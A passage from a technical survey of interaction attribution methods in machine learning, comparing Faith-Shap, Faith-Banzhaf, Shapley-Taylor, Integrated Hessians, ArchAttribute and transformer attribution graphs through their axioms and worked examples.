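Here the empty set also has a score, which acts as a constant. An index is "faithful" in their sense if it solves this problem for some positive weights μ. Every faithful index is linear. Interaction completeness holds exactly when the empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which forces the estimates for those two sets to be correct. Tsai and colleagues prove that only one faithful index also satisfies symmetry and dummy, and that its weights for the other sets are proportional to

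(n − 1)/(C(n, s) · s · (n − s)), where s is the size of S.

At order 1, this regression produces the Shapley values, and KernelSHAP uses it to estimate them.

For x1·x2·x3, symmetry gives every feature the same value a and every pair the same value b, and completeness requires 3a + 3b = 1. The estimate is a for one feature alone and 2a + b, or a + 1/3, for two features. The true output is 0 in both cases. Sets of one and two features have equal weight, so the squared error is proportional to a² + (a + 1/3)², which is smallest when a = −1/6 and b = 1/2. The estimates are then too low by 1/6 for single features and too high by 1/6 for pairs. Shapley-Taylor estimates single features correctly but is too high by 1/3 for every pair, and its total squared error is twice as large.

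For a product of t ≥ 2 features, Faith-Shap at order 2 gives each feature −2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) and each pair 6/(t(t + 1)).

### Faith-Banzhaf

Giving all sets the same weight, including the empty and the full set, produces Faith-Banzhaf instead. Tsai and colleagues prove that, for three or more features, it is the only faithful index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and generalized 2-efficiency. Generalized 2-efficiency applies when two features are merged into one that is either wholly present or wholly absent. At order 1, the merged feature's score must equal the sum of the two original scores. At order 2, its interaction with a third feature must equal the sum of the two original features' interactions with that feature.

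Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) defend the axiom in *High Dimensional Model Explanations* with an example from text processing. One program may treat "isn't" as a single unit, while another splits it into "is" and "n't". They want the scores of the two pieces to add up to the score of the whole word, so that the explanation does not depend on how a program splits the text. Shapley values do not have this property. In x1·x2·x3, features 1 and 2 each have a Shapley value of 1/3, but merging them leaves a product of two features, in which the merged feature gets 1/2 instead of 2/3. The Banzhaf values do add up, with 1/4 for each of the two features and 1/2 for the merged one.

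For a product of t features, with t at least 2, order-2 Faith-Banzhaf gives each feature −(t − 2)/2^(t−1), each pair 1/2^(t−2) and the empty set (t − 1)(t − 2)/2^(t+1). For x1·x2·x3, these scores are −1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The resulting estimates miss the true output by 1/8 on all eight sets of features, including the full set, so completeness fails.

Completeness and 2-efficiency contradict each other at order 1. Merging two features in a product of t features leaves a product of t − 1, so 2-efficiency requires each feature's share to halve whenever the product gains a feature, but completeness requires each share to be 1/t. They are compatible at order 2, where 2-efficiency restricts only the pair scores. One could keep the Faith-Banzhaf pair scores and adjust the single-feature scores to satisfy completeness, but the scores would no longer be the best fit under equal weights.

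Patel and colleagues give up completeness deliberately. Their measure, the Banzhaf interaction index, gives the largest reported groups the same scores as Faith-Banzhaf. They derive it from symmetry, generalized 2-efficiency, monotonicity (a group's score must rise when its joint effects rise), and the condition that the score for the group of all features equals its Möbius coefficient. They don't assume linearity, but the only measure that satisfies these conditions is linear, much as in Young's theorem for the Shapley value. They compare their scores to gradients, which describe how fast the output changes with the features rather than dividing up its total.

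### The corrected Shapley interaction index

Bordt and von Luxburg build their index, *n*-Shapley Values or *n*-SII, one order at a time. Order 1 is the Shapley value. At order k, groups of k features get their Shapley interaction index, written SII_S here. Every smaller group S keeps its score from order k − 1, plus a correction:

B_(k−|S|) · the sum of SII_U over all groups U of k features that contain S.

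The B's are the Bernoulli numbers, with B_1 = −1/2 and B_2 = 1/6, and they preserve completeness. At order 2, the correction is the subtraction described in the previous section, which leaves each feature in x1·x2·x3 with −1/6. At order 3, the group of three gets 1, each pair falls to 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, and each feature rises to −1/6 + 1/6 = 0. These values are the Möbius coefficients. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* computes the Shapley interaction index exactly for causal models, then applies the same recursion.

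This index comes from a construction and, unlike the other two, has no uniqueness theorem. At order 2, one can still state its extra requirement as the axiom that each pair must keep its Shapley interaction index. Completeness then determines the values of the single features.

Bordt and von Luxburg draw their explanations as bar charts that divide each interaction equally among its features, so that every feature's bar adds up to its Shapley value. This helps readers who already know Shapley values, but it is no reason to prefer the corrected index, because every interaction index that satisfies interaction completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry has the same property. Dividing its scores equally gives an attribution that satisfies Shapley's four axioms, and only the Shapley value satisfies all four. For x1·x2·x3, each feature receives 0 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 under Shapley-Taylor and −1/6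 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/3 under Faith-Shap.

### Where the measures differ

The table shows the order-2 scores for products of three and four features. The totals exclude the empty set's score, which is 1/8 for Faith-Banzhaf and 0 for the others.

| Measure | Each feature in x1·x2·x3 | Each pair | Total | Each feature in x1·x2·x3·x4 | Each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index, with Shapley values for single features | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
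| Corrected index | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/4 | 1/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/5 | 3/10 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |

The corrected index and Faith-Shap agree for three factors, so it takes a product of four to tell them apart.

All the pair scores in the table are averages of the same quantity. Suppose each of the other features is present with probability z, independently of the rest, and take the expected joint effect of the pair. For features 1 and 2 in x1·x2·x3 it is z, because their joint effect is 1 if feature 3 is present and 0 otherwise. In the product of four it is z². The measures average this quantity over z with different weights:

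- The Shapley interaction index and its corrected version weight all values of z equally.
- Shapley-Taylor uses the weight 2(1 − z), which favours situations where few other features are present. The weight comes from the remainder term of a Taylor series, hence the name.
- Faith-Shap uses 6z(1 − z), which favours situations where about half of the others are present.
- Faith-Banzhaf uses only z = 1/2.

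Averaging z with these weights gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2, and averaging z² gives 1/3, 1/6, 3/10 and 1/4, as in the table. At order 2, choosing the axiom that makes the measure unique amounts to deciding which situations should count most when we ask whether two features interact.

### The test cases

Both camps support their measures with small examples in which they think the right answer is obvious. Dhamdhere and colleagues use x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1·x2·x3 and expect each feature to get 1 and each pair to get c/3, which are the scores Shapley-Taylor gives. They object that the corrected index can give features negative scores. The same objection applies to Faith-Shap, which was introduced later. On this example, the corrected index and Faith-Shap both give each pair c/2 and each feature 1 − c/6, which is negative when c is greater than 6.

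With c = 12, for example, the true output is 1 with one feature present, 2 with two and 15 with all three. Faith-Shap scores each feature −1 and each pair 6, so its estimates are −1, 4 and 15. Shapley-Taylor scores each feature 1 and each pair 4, so its estimates are 1, 6 and 15. Faith-Shap has half the total squared error of Shapley-Taylor, but it gives the wrong sign for the effect of a feature alone.

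Their second example is the majority vote described in the previous section. With n ≥ 3 features, Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to each feature and 2/(n(n − 1)) to each pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues conclude that majority votes are "all about interaction", which they find reasonable. With three features, Faith-Shap and the corrected index instead give 1/3 to each feature and 0 to each pair. When two of the three features are present, the true output is 1. The Faith-Shap estimate is 2/3, while the Shapley-Taylor estimate is 1/3 because Shapley-Taylor at order 2 must spread the negative coefficient of the full group over the pairs.

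Tsai and colleagues designed a case that favours their own measure. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two, so one person alone produces nothing. A larger group of s people produces s, less p for each pair in the group, because any two people fail to cooperate with probability p. Tsai and colleagues expect each person to get a score of about 1 and each pair a score of about −p.

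| Measure, order 2 | Each person, p = 0.1 | Each pair | Each person, p = 0.2 | Each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 | 1.08 | −0.213 |
| Corrected index | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper lists the uncorrected Shapley interaction index, and the table applies the correction to it.)

At p = 0.2, all eleven people together produce 11 − 0.2·55 = 0. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 because nobody produces anything alone, and completeness and symmetry then require every pair to get 0 too. The whole explanation is zeros, although groups of five or six people produce 3. This is a serious failure for an order-2 explanation, though at order 3 the pairs would get 1.8.

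The example is also easy for Faith-Shap. For all but 11 of the 2,048 groups, the output is exactly a sum of single and pair terms, with scores of 1 and −p. The exceptions are the 11 one-person groups, which have little effect on Faith-Shap's least-squares fit but are the groups from which Shapley-Taylor takes its single scores.

### Which axiom is unnatural?

Tsai and colleagues call the interaction distribution axiom much less natural than Shapley's original axioms. They argue that it favours the largest reported groups and gives too little information about smaller ones, because a single feature's score depends only on what the feature does alone. Dhamdhere and colleagues partly concede this, describing their top-order scores as "reductive" because they include every interaction too large to report. They recommend raising the order to reduce the problem.

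Patel and colleagues add that Shapley-Taylor violates monotonicity for groups below the top order. In c·x1·x2·x3, the joint effect of features 1 and 2 grows with c whenever feature 3 is present, but at order 3 the pair's score is 0 for every c. Patel and colleagues' own measure gives the pair c/2 (the paper prints c, which contradicts its formula). Their objection is weakened by the fact that Shapley-Taylor at order 3 still reports the growing effect, since it gives the group of three a score of c.

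Faith-Shap is open to a similar criticism. The four standard axioms don't single it out, since Shapley-Taylor satisfies them too. Tsai and colleagues present Faith-Shap as following from those axioms without an artificial addition, but their theorem singles it out only by considering just best-fit indices, and this restriction is in effect a fifth axiom. Best fit also constrains all the scores together, so it doesn't give any single score a simple meaning. In x1·x2·x3, for example, each feature gets −1/6, which can't be an average of the feature's effects because no feature ever lowers the output. Fumagalli and colleagues note that Faith-Shap's scores below the top order have no known simple formula in terms of joint effects.

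Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor both reduce to the Shapley value at order 1, so the original axioms cannot determine which to use. There is a good case for Faith-Shap if people will add up the scores to predict what happens when features are removed. Shapley-Taylor is easier to defend if they will read a single feature's score as the effect of that feature alone. It also has the advantage that a group's score stays the same at every order above the group's size.

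### Joint Shapley values

A group can also get credit for everything it contributes, including what its members would contribute separately. *Joint Shapley values* (Harris, Pymar and Rowat, 2021) extends the axioms to this kind of credit. Its joint null axiom gives zero to a group that adds nothing to any set of other features. This axiom, linearity, interaction completeness and two symmetry axioms together determine a single measure for each order. The measure is a weighted sum of the changes v(S ∪ T) − v(S) from adding the group T to sets S of other features.

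In the running example, the features get 8/3 and 10/3 and the pair gets 3, for a total of 9. The pair still gets 1 for x1 + 2·x2, which has no interaction. A group with an unused feature can also have a nonzero score, so the measure violates the dummy axiom for groups. Harris and colleagues present it as a complement to interaction indices. It can show how much a phrase matters to a prediction, but not whether the words in the phrase depend on each other.

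### Computing the measures for large models

Like the Shapley interaction index, the other measures generally require all 2^n values of v to compute exactly. An exception is Shapley-Taylor's single scores at order 2, which require only n + 1 values.

Tsai and colleagues compared how many model runs each index needs to estimate the pair scores to a fixed accuracy. For film reviews of 15 words, Faith-Shap needed 887 runs, Shapley-Taylor 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. For bank-marketing data with 17 features, the numbers were 894, 7,368 and 10,422. They estimated Faith-Shap with regression and the others with random orders, so part of the advantage may come from the estimation method rather than the index.

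Fumagalli and colleagues developed SHAP-IQ, an estimator that works for any index satisfying linearity, dummy and symmetry, so these indices don't each need a separate method. It uses every run of the model to update all the scores at once. Its estimates preserve completeness for Shapley-Taylor and the corrected index but not for Faith-Shap. This work led to the software package shapiq, which Thies and colleagues used for their 2026 experiments.

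Exact computation has also improved. *TT-FSI* (2026) computes Faith-Shap with tensor trains, which store a huge table as a chain of small ones. This reduces memory exponentially, but the running time still grows with 2^n. *Interaction Tensor SHAP* (2025) applies a similar idea to Shapley-Taylor. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* computes interactions of a given order in polynomial time when the model is itself a tensor network with moderate internal dimensions.

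For language models, researchers have mostly looked for the few interactions that matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles inputs of about 1,000 features, while earlier interaction methods stopped near 20. It writes v as a sum of Fourier terms, each of which changes sign whenever a feature in its group is switched on or off, and assumes that only a few terms are large. It uses an error-correcting code to choose which words to hide, so that the large terms can be decoded from the model's outputs, much as a receiver recovers a message from a noisy signal. In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the method finds the positive interaction between "never" and "fails", whereas methods that score single words treat each of the two as positive.

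SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input of 100 features. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this roughly tenfold by fitting decision trees to the outputs and reading the Fourier terms off the trees. They rely on a pattern they found in two tasks. When a group of features has a large Fourier term, so do more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one feature from it. They take this as evidence that language models build large interactions on smaller ones. However, the Fourier form may explain part of the pattern, because even the product x1·x2·x3 has Fourier terms of equal size, 1/8, for all eight subsets of its features.

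About 200 Fourier terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set in the sentiment and image-captioning tasks. Closed formulas can then convert these terms into Shapley values, Faith-Shap or other indices without running the model again. Switching to a different axiom therefore takes almost no extra computation, and a user can compare several indices on the same data.

The usual measure of success in this work favours Faith-Banzhaf. Kang and colleagues hide random sets of words, with every set equally likely, and check how well the explanation predicts the output. Faith-Banzhaf is defined to minimise exactly this error for its order. In their experiments it was competitive at high orders, but the computation it needed grew quickly because it lists every group of words up to that size.

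Thies and colleagues' tree-based method extracts interactions faster than ProxySPEX and covers up to ten indices. They used it to compute order-2 Faith-Banzhaf scores for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on 200 pairs with about 60 to 72 features each. The version that used only the trees beat both ProxySPEX and the original regression method. Correcting for the trees' errors took about ten times as long and did not improve the result.

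Interactions among many features remain hard to measure when v is an average over data. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, whose output depends on a single interaction among a known number of features. With up to a million samples for estimating v, they could measure a three-feature interaction precisely, but they could only detect the presence of a seven-feature interaction. With too few samples, the estimates included spurious interactions among smaller groups of features.

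## What changes for continuous inputs and inside neural networks?

The interaction measures of the last two sections treat every feature as either on or off. But many inputs vary by degrees, and so do activations, the numbers that units inside a network pass to each other. Completeness and linearity can hold together for both continuous inputs and activations. Several methods achieve this by fixing something in advance, such as a grouping of the features or part of the network, and the axioms then hold only for that choice.

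### Synergy functions

For a single input, the Möbius coefficient of a group is a number. If the baseline stays fixed and the input varies, the coefficient becomes a function of the input, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call a synergy function. In the running example, f = x1 + 2·x2 + 6·x1·x2 with baseline (0, 0), the synergy functions are x1, 2·x2 and 6·x1·x2. They equal 1, 2 and 6 at the input (1, 1), and 0.5, 2 and 3 at (0.5, 1). Synergy functions need not be simple products. With the same baseline, those of the model x1² + sin(x2) + x1·x2² are also its three terms. A group's synergy function is zero whenever one of its features has its baseline value.

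Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that synergy functions are the only way to give every group a number under four axioms:

- Completeness, with the sum taken over all non-empty groups.
- The dummy axiom.
- Linearity of zero-valued functions: if a group gets zero in model G, adding G to another model does not change the group's number.
- The baseline test: if the output stays constant while only the features of S vary and all others keep their baseline values, S gets zero.

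To find the number for a group S in a model F, let F_S be the same model with every feature outside S held at its baseline. The difference F − F_S is zero whenever only the features of S vary, so S gets zero in it by the baseline test. By the third axiom, S then has the same number in F as in F_S. Any group that reaches outside S gets zero in F_S by the dummy axiom, so the numbers for S and its subgroups must sum to the change in F_S. This determines the number for each single feature, then for each pair, and so on up to the largest group.

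The third axiom is weaker than linearity because it doesn't apply when a group has a nonzero number in both models. The resulting method is still fully linear.

### From monomials to smooth models

A measure with a limited order still has to split the synergy functions of groups that are too large to report. Measures based on switches split them evenly, while gradient methods can take their shape into account, as integrated gradients did with x1^100·x2. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that the designer of a gradient method only has to decide how to split monomials, which are products of powers such as x1²·x2, with each feature measured from its baseline. The argument has three steps:

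1. The Taylor series around the baseline writes a smooth model as a sum of monomials.
2. By linearity, the attributions for any finite part of the series are the sums of the attributions for its monomials.
3. Linearity does not cover an infinite sum, so a continuity axiom requires the attributions for longer and longer parts of the series to approach those for the model.

The function x1·(e^x2 − 1) has the series x1·x2 + x1·x2²/2 + x1·x2³/6 and so on. Integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) splits each monomial in proportion to the exponents, so feature 1 gets half of the first term, a third of the second and a quarter of the third. At (1, 1), feature 1's shares of all the terms add up to e − 2, or about 0.72, and feature 2 gets 1, for a total of about 1.72. Integrating the slopes directly gives the same numbers.

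The theorem needs a restriction that the paper omits. It assumes that the Taylor series of an analytic model converges at every input, but the series of the sigmoid function around 0 diverges at an input of 4. No complete method can satisfy the continuity axiom there, because the partial sums it would have to match do not converge. The approach still works if the axiom uses other polynomials, since some sequence of polynomials always approximates a smooth model and its slopes over the whole range of inputs.

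### Integrated Hessians

Integrated gradients can also measure interactions if one applies it twice. The attribution to feature i is itself a function of the input, so one can attribute it to the features in turn. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, call this method Integrated Hessians. The part of feature i's attribution that goes to a different feature j is

Γ_ij = (x_i − x_i′)(x_j − x_j′) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st · ∂²F/∂x_i∂x_j(x′ + st(x − x′)) ds dt.

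The main effect Γ_ii has the same form, with the second derivative in x_i, plus an extra term:

(x_i − x_i′) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i(x′ + st(x − x′)) ds dt.

A pair's score is Γ_ij + Γ_ji, and the two parts are equal.

The method is complete because integrated gradients is complete at both steps. For each feature i, the numbers Γ_ij sum over j to that feature's attribution, and the attributions sum to the total change. The method is also linear because both steps are linear.

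For x1·x2, integrated gradients gives each feature x1·x2/2. The second application splits each half evenly again, so at (1, 1) each feature gets a main effect of 1/4 and the pair gets 1/2. But neither feature has any effect alone. The baseline test for measures of limited order requires a pure interaction to be credited only to its own group if that group is small enough to report, so each feature should get 0 and the pair should get 1. In the running example, Integrated Hessians gives 2.5, 3.5 and 3, matching the row with p_2 = 1/4 in the earlier table of order-2 measures.

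Uneven exponents make the violation worse. In x1^100·x2, feature 1 gets about 98% of the output as its main effect and the pair gets less than 2%, even though the output is zero unless both features differ from the baseline.

Janizek and colleagues interpret Γ_ij as the importance of feature i explained by the value of feature j. This differs from the effect of a feature alone. Integrated Hessians can reveal effects that single-feature attributions hide. For example, the function x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 is 1 when exactly one of two binary features is on. At (1, 1), integrated gradients gives both features 0, just as it does at the baseline. Integrated Hessians gives each feature 1/2 and the pair −1, which shows that the individual effects and the interaction cancel.

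In a simulation with 10 features and 20 interacting pairs, the method identified the largest interactions faster than its competitors, except for a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index. That index takes much longer to compute, and Janizek and colleagues estimated that it would need about 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 predictions with 500 features each.

### The repair, and networks with kinks

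Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the method by reporting the synergy functions of single features and pairs directly and applying Integrated Hessians only to the rest. The two features and their pair then get 0, 0 and 1 in the product x1·x2, and 1, 2 and 6 in the running example. In x1·x2·x3, each feature gets 1/9 and each pair gets 2/9.

They also define Sum of Powers, which divides each monomial with more than two features only among pairs of those features. For x1²·x2·x3, the two pairs that contain feature 1 get 3/8 each and the remaining pair gets 1/4. When all exponents are 1, it gives the same result as Shapley-Taylor.

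The repair removes the link to integrated gradients. In the original method, a feature's main effect plus half of each of its pair scores equals its integrated-gradients attribution. After the repair, the pair score in x1^100·x2 is the whole output, and halving that score gives the equal split of the Shapley value instead. The baseline test requires this result, so a designer has to choose between passing the test and keeping the link.

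Networks built from ReLU units need one more adjustment, because their second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they do not exist. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1, but a program that evaluates the formulas above assigns 0 to the pair and about 0.15 to each feature. These scores miss the interaction and violate completeness, since they sum to about 0.3 instead of 1.

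Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with the smooth function SoftPlus, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βx)), without retraining the network. (The paper prints the exponent with a minus sign, but that function decreases as x increases.) As β grows, SoftPlus approaches ReLU, and the scores in the example approach 0.327 for each feature and 0.347 for the pair. These sum to 1, apart from rounding. A larger β also makes the integral harder to compute. For a single layer, their bound on the number of evaluation points grows with β², though in practice they needed fewer than 300.

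### Higher orders

*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) extends this construction to any order. It treats attribution to feature i as an operator A_i that turns one function into another. Applying two operators gives the Γ_ij of Integrated Hessians, and applying three gives attributions to triples of features. Each A_i is linear, so applying several in sequence is also linear. Summing over one index recovers the attributions of the next lower order, so completeness also carries over.

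Each application of integrated gradients to a monomial multiplies it by one feature's share of the exponents. If we add up all order-k scores that involve the same group of features, the group's fraction of the output is the probability that k random draws, weighted by these shares, pick exactly the features in that group. For x1·x2, the pair gets 1/2 at order 2, 3/4 at order 3 and 7/8 at order 4. The violation of the baseline test therefore shrinks as the order rises, but for x1^100·x2 the pair reaches half the output only at about order 70, which is far too high to compute by listing every combination.

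Higher-order scores can still reveal structure that pairwise scores miss. The product x1·x2·x3 and the sum x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3 both have nonzero scores for all three pairs at order 2, but only the product has a nonzero score for the three features together at order 3. Butler and colleagues tested this on a model trained on 500 noisy samples from a known function of eight features, and the scores matched that function's interactions. In data on Taipei house prices, three randomly chosen houses had different attributions but similar interaction graphs.

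### Groups that depend on the model

Some researchers object to scoring a group by its surplus at all. If a film review contains both "bad" and "awful", the second word adds less than it would alone, so the pair has a positive interaction although both words are negative. Janizek and colleagues regard such scores as evidence of saturation. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, consider them uninterpretable and propose ArchAttribute, which scores a group by its entire effect:

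score of S = v(S) − v(∅).

In the running example, this gives 1 to feature 1, 2 to feature 2 and 9 to the pair. These sum to 12, so ArchAttribute is not complete over all groups. It is complete when the features are split into disjoint groups that do not interact with each other. For the model x1·x2 + x3, those groups are {1, 2} and {3}, which get x1·x2 and x3. In the running example, the two features interact, so they form one group, which gets 9. Tsang and colleagues turn this into an axiom called Set Attribution. If a model is a sum of functions of disjoint groups, each group should get the value of its own function. Shapley-Taylor violates this axiom in the running example because it gives the pair 6 instead of 9.

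A companion method, ArchDetect, finds the partition. It measures the interaction of every pair of features twice, once with all other features at their baseline values and once with them at their input values, and then merges interacting pairs that share a feature. In x1·x2 + x2·x3 + x3·x4, all four features end up in one group whose score is the total change in the output, so the explanation is complete but gives the user no new information.

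ArchDetect can also miss interactions that appear only when some of the other features are present and some are absent. Tsang and colleagues assume that these interactions do not matter, but a single ReLU unit can produce one. An example is ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 2) with baseline 0 and all inputs equal to 1. The output is 0 with up to two features present, 1 with three and 2 with four. For any pair, the measured interaction is 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 with the others absent and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 with the others present. ArchDetect therefore treats the features as independent, and ArchAttribute gives each of them 0, even though the output is 2 higher than at the baseline.

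Linearity depends on the partition too. For any fixed group, v(S) − v(∅) is linear in the model, but different models can have different partitions, and Tsang and colleagues prove linearity only for models that share one. In the running example, x1 + 2·x2 has two groups, with scores of 1 and 2, and 6·x1·x2 has one group, with a score of 6. Adding the two explanations gives three scores, 1, 2 and 6, but the combined model has one group, with a score of 9. The map from a model to its complete explanation is therefore not linear. Guided integrated gradients loses linearity in the same way, because its path depends on the model.

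Using one partition for every model restores linearity but loses completeness wherever features interact across groups. Someone who only wants to compare a few models can merge groups until none of those models has interactions across groups. With {1, 2} as the common group, the group's attributions in the two models above are 3 and 6, which add up to 9, but the explanation no longer separates the two features.

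### Attribution between layers

Attribution can also run from one layer of a network to the next, with the earlier layer's activations as the features. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses integrated gradients for this. Let z be the vector of activations in one layer and F_i(z) the activation of unit i in the next. With a baseline of zero, the attribution to z_j is z_j times the average partial derivative of F_i with respect to z_j along the straight line from zero to z.

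One proposal adds consistency under changes of coordinates to familiar axioms such as completeness and linearity. Income and debt are natural axes for a loan application, but many sets of axes can describe a vector of hidden activations equally well. This argument is less convincing for the outputs of ReLU units, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. If one axis points along the activation vector, all other coordinates are zero, so that axis should get the whole attribution. Integrated gradients satisfies this requirement because its straight path from zero stays on that axis.

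Routes other than the straight line can give a nonzero attribution to a coordinate that is 0 at both the baseline and the input. Take F = z1²·z2 at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), and describe the same activations by u = (z1 + z2)/2 and w = (z1 − z2)/2, so that u = 1 and w = 0. A route that raises z1 first and then z2 moves w up to 1/2 and back to 0, which gives w an attribution of −1/6. Integrated gradients follows the straight line, where w stays at 0, so it gives u the whole output of 1.

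The Shapley value would also give w zero if it were recomputed in the new coordinates, since w then stays at its baseline. The advantage of integrated gradients is that its attributions are consistent across coordinates, because a single vector of average slopes, here (2/3, 1/3), determines them for every choice of axes. Bushnaq and colleagues describe integrated gradients as the only method with all their properties, but proving this through monotone paths also requires a positivity axiom, as the 2017 claim did.

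The baselines in different layers must also match. If b is the baseline in one layer, the attributions for unit i in the next layer sum to F_i(z) − F_i(b). The following step starts from the next layer's own baseline, so the two steps are consistent only if F maps b to that baseline. Using zero as the baseline in every layer fails this condition for a sigmoid unit, which maps 0 to 1/2. Using average activations can fail too. If an activation is −1 or 1 equally often, its average is 0, which ReLU maps to 0, but the average ReLU output is 1/2.

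Bushnaq and colleagues treat the network's constants as extra activations, so that every layer maps zero to zero. Part of the credit then goes to the constants, as in the full gradient. Another solution is to run one reference input through the network and use its activations as the baseline in every layer, though someone must choose that input.

A graph of the whole network needs one number for each connection, averaged over many inputs. Positive and negative attributions can cancel in a plain average, so Bushnaq and colleagues use the root mean square, the square root of the average squared attribution. Suppose an output of 1 splits into (1, 0) for one input and (−1, 2) for another. The plain averages are 0 and 1, which sum correctly but make the first activation look irrelevant. The root mean squares are 1 and about 1.41, which sum to 2.41 instead of 1, so completeness fails. Linearity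 also fails, because root mean squares are never negative.

Bushnaq and colleagues used these graphs to test new axes for each layer. In an image classifier and a small network trained on modular addition, the new axes captured more of the features that matter for the computation than a standard set did. In two language models, they brought no substantial improvement.

### Attribution graphs

Language models are usually transformers, which keep a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). Their MLP layers process each vector separately, and their attention layers copy information between tokens. Each attention layer is made up of parts called heads. Each head has an attention pattern, a set of weights that determines how much it copies from each token.

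At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built graphs of the steps by which a language model arrives at its next token. They trained a substitute for the MLP layers whose units often have a recognisable meaning, such as responding to a particular name. For one prompt, they then froze the attention patterns and the denominators that normalise the vectors, treating both as constants. With these parts frozen, the input to each unit is a linear function of the earlier units' activations. The edge from unit s to unit t is

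A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of s and w is a constant slope. The edges into t sum exactly to its input before the unit applies its threshold. No integral is necessary, because the slope is the same all the way from zero to a_s.

This linearity holds only for one prompt, because a different prompt has different attention patterns and therefore different slopes. The sums are also exact only because the graph contains error nodes, which supply whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. Any method can be made complete by adding such a remainder, so the size of the remainder matters. Ameisen and colleagues measure it with a "completeness score", the share of the input to important nodes that does not come from error nodes. Their main substitute, with 10 million units, scored 0.80. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the approach to image generators, reports larger gaps.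 In its simplified graphs, learned units supply 46% of the input to units that process the image, and error nodes supply 30%. For units that process the text prompt, learned units supply 84%.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential nodes, and the remaining edges no longer sum exactly. To measure influence along paths of several steps, they drop the edges' signs and rescale those into each node to sum to 1. The resulting scores correlated at 0.72 with the effects of switching units off in the real model. When they changed a unit's activation, the frozen version and the real model responded similarly one layer later, but their responses differed more in later layers.

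An attention head copies the product of its attention weight, x1, and the token's content, x2. Freezing the attention patterns settles the old dispute over products by giving x2 all the credit for x1·x2, whereas the Shapley value and integrated gradients would give each factor half. Adding features in a fixed order, with attention first, gives the same result as freezing. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the direct effects are exact but leave out the units' influence on the attention patterns.

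For some prompts, that influence is the main thing to explain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with the word "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier token "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to it, presumably because the name had followed "Aunt" before. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

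### Attributing attention to pairs

A head computes its attention pattern from scores, one for each pair of tokens. The token that receives the information supplies a query vector q, and the token that the head might copy from supplies a key vector k. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector while the other stays fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write both vectors as sums of learned units, a constant and an error, and multiply out:

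score = the sum, over all parts i of q and j of k, of q_i · W · k_j,

where W is a matrix that belongs to the head. The terms add up exactly to the score. Each term involves at most one unit from each token, so there are no larger groups whose credit one would have to divide. The pairwise terms are simply the Möbius coefficients of the score, and the disagreements between interaction measures do not arise.

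In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads respond to pairs in which the key-side unit represents the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed that unit in these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attend more to tokens with an active "correct answer" unit. Moving that unit's activation to a wrong option changed the model's answer.

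A function called softmax turns the scores into the attention pattern, a set of weights that sum to 1, so each token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. If two tokens both score 5, each gets a weight of 1/2, but if the second scores 0, the first gets 0.993 although its own score is the same. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every token, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that kept the head from attending elsewhere. One partial remedy is to explain a token's score minus the average score of the others, which reflects some of this dependence and still splits exactly into pairs.

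These scores are also hard to connect to the graph, because the number of possible paths through attention heads between two distant units grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by introducing learned units at every layer, so that no edge passes through more than one head in sequence. Their graph can then explain attention, but its edges cross the model's real MLP layers, which are not linear. The edges are therefore not linear either, unlike those in earlier graphs, and the attributions may hold only for the specific prompt.

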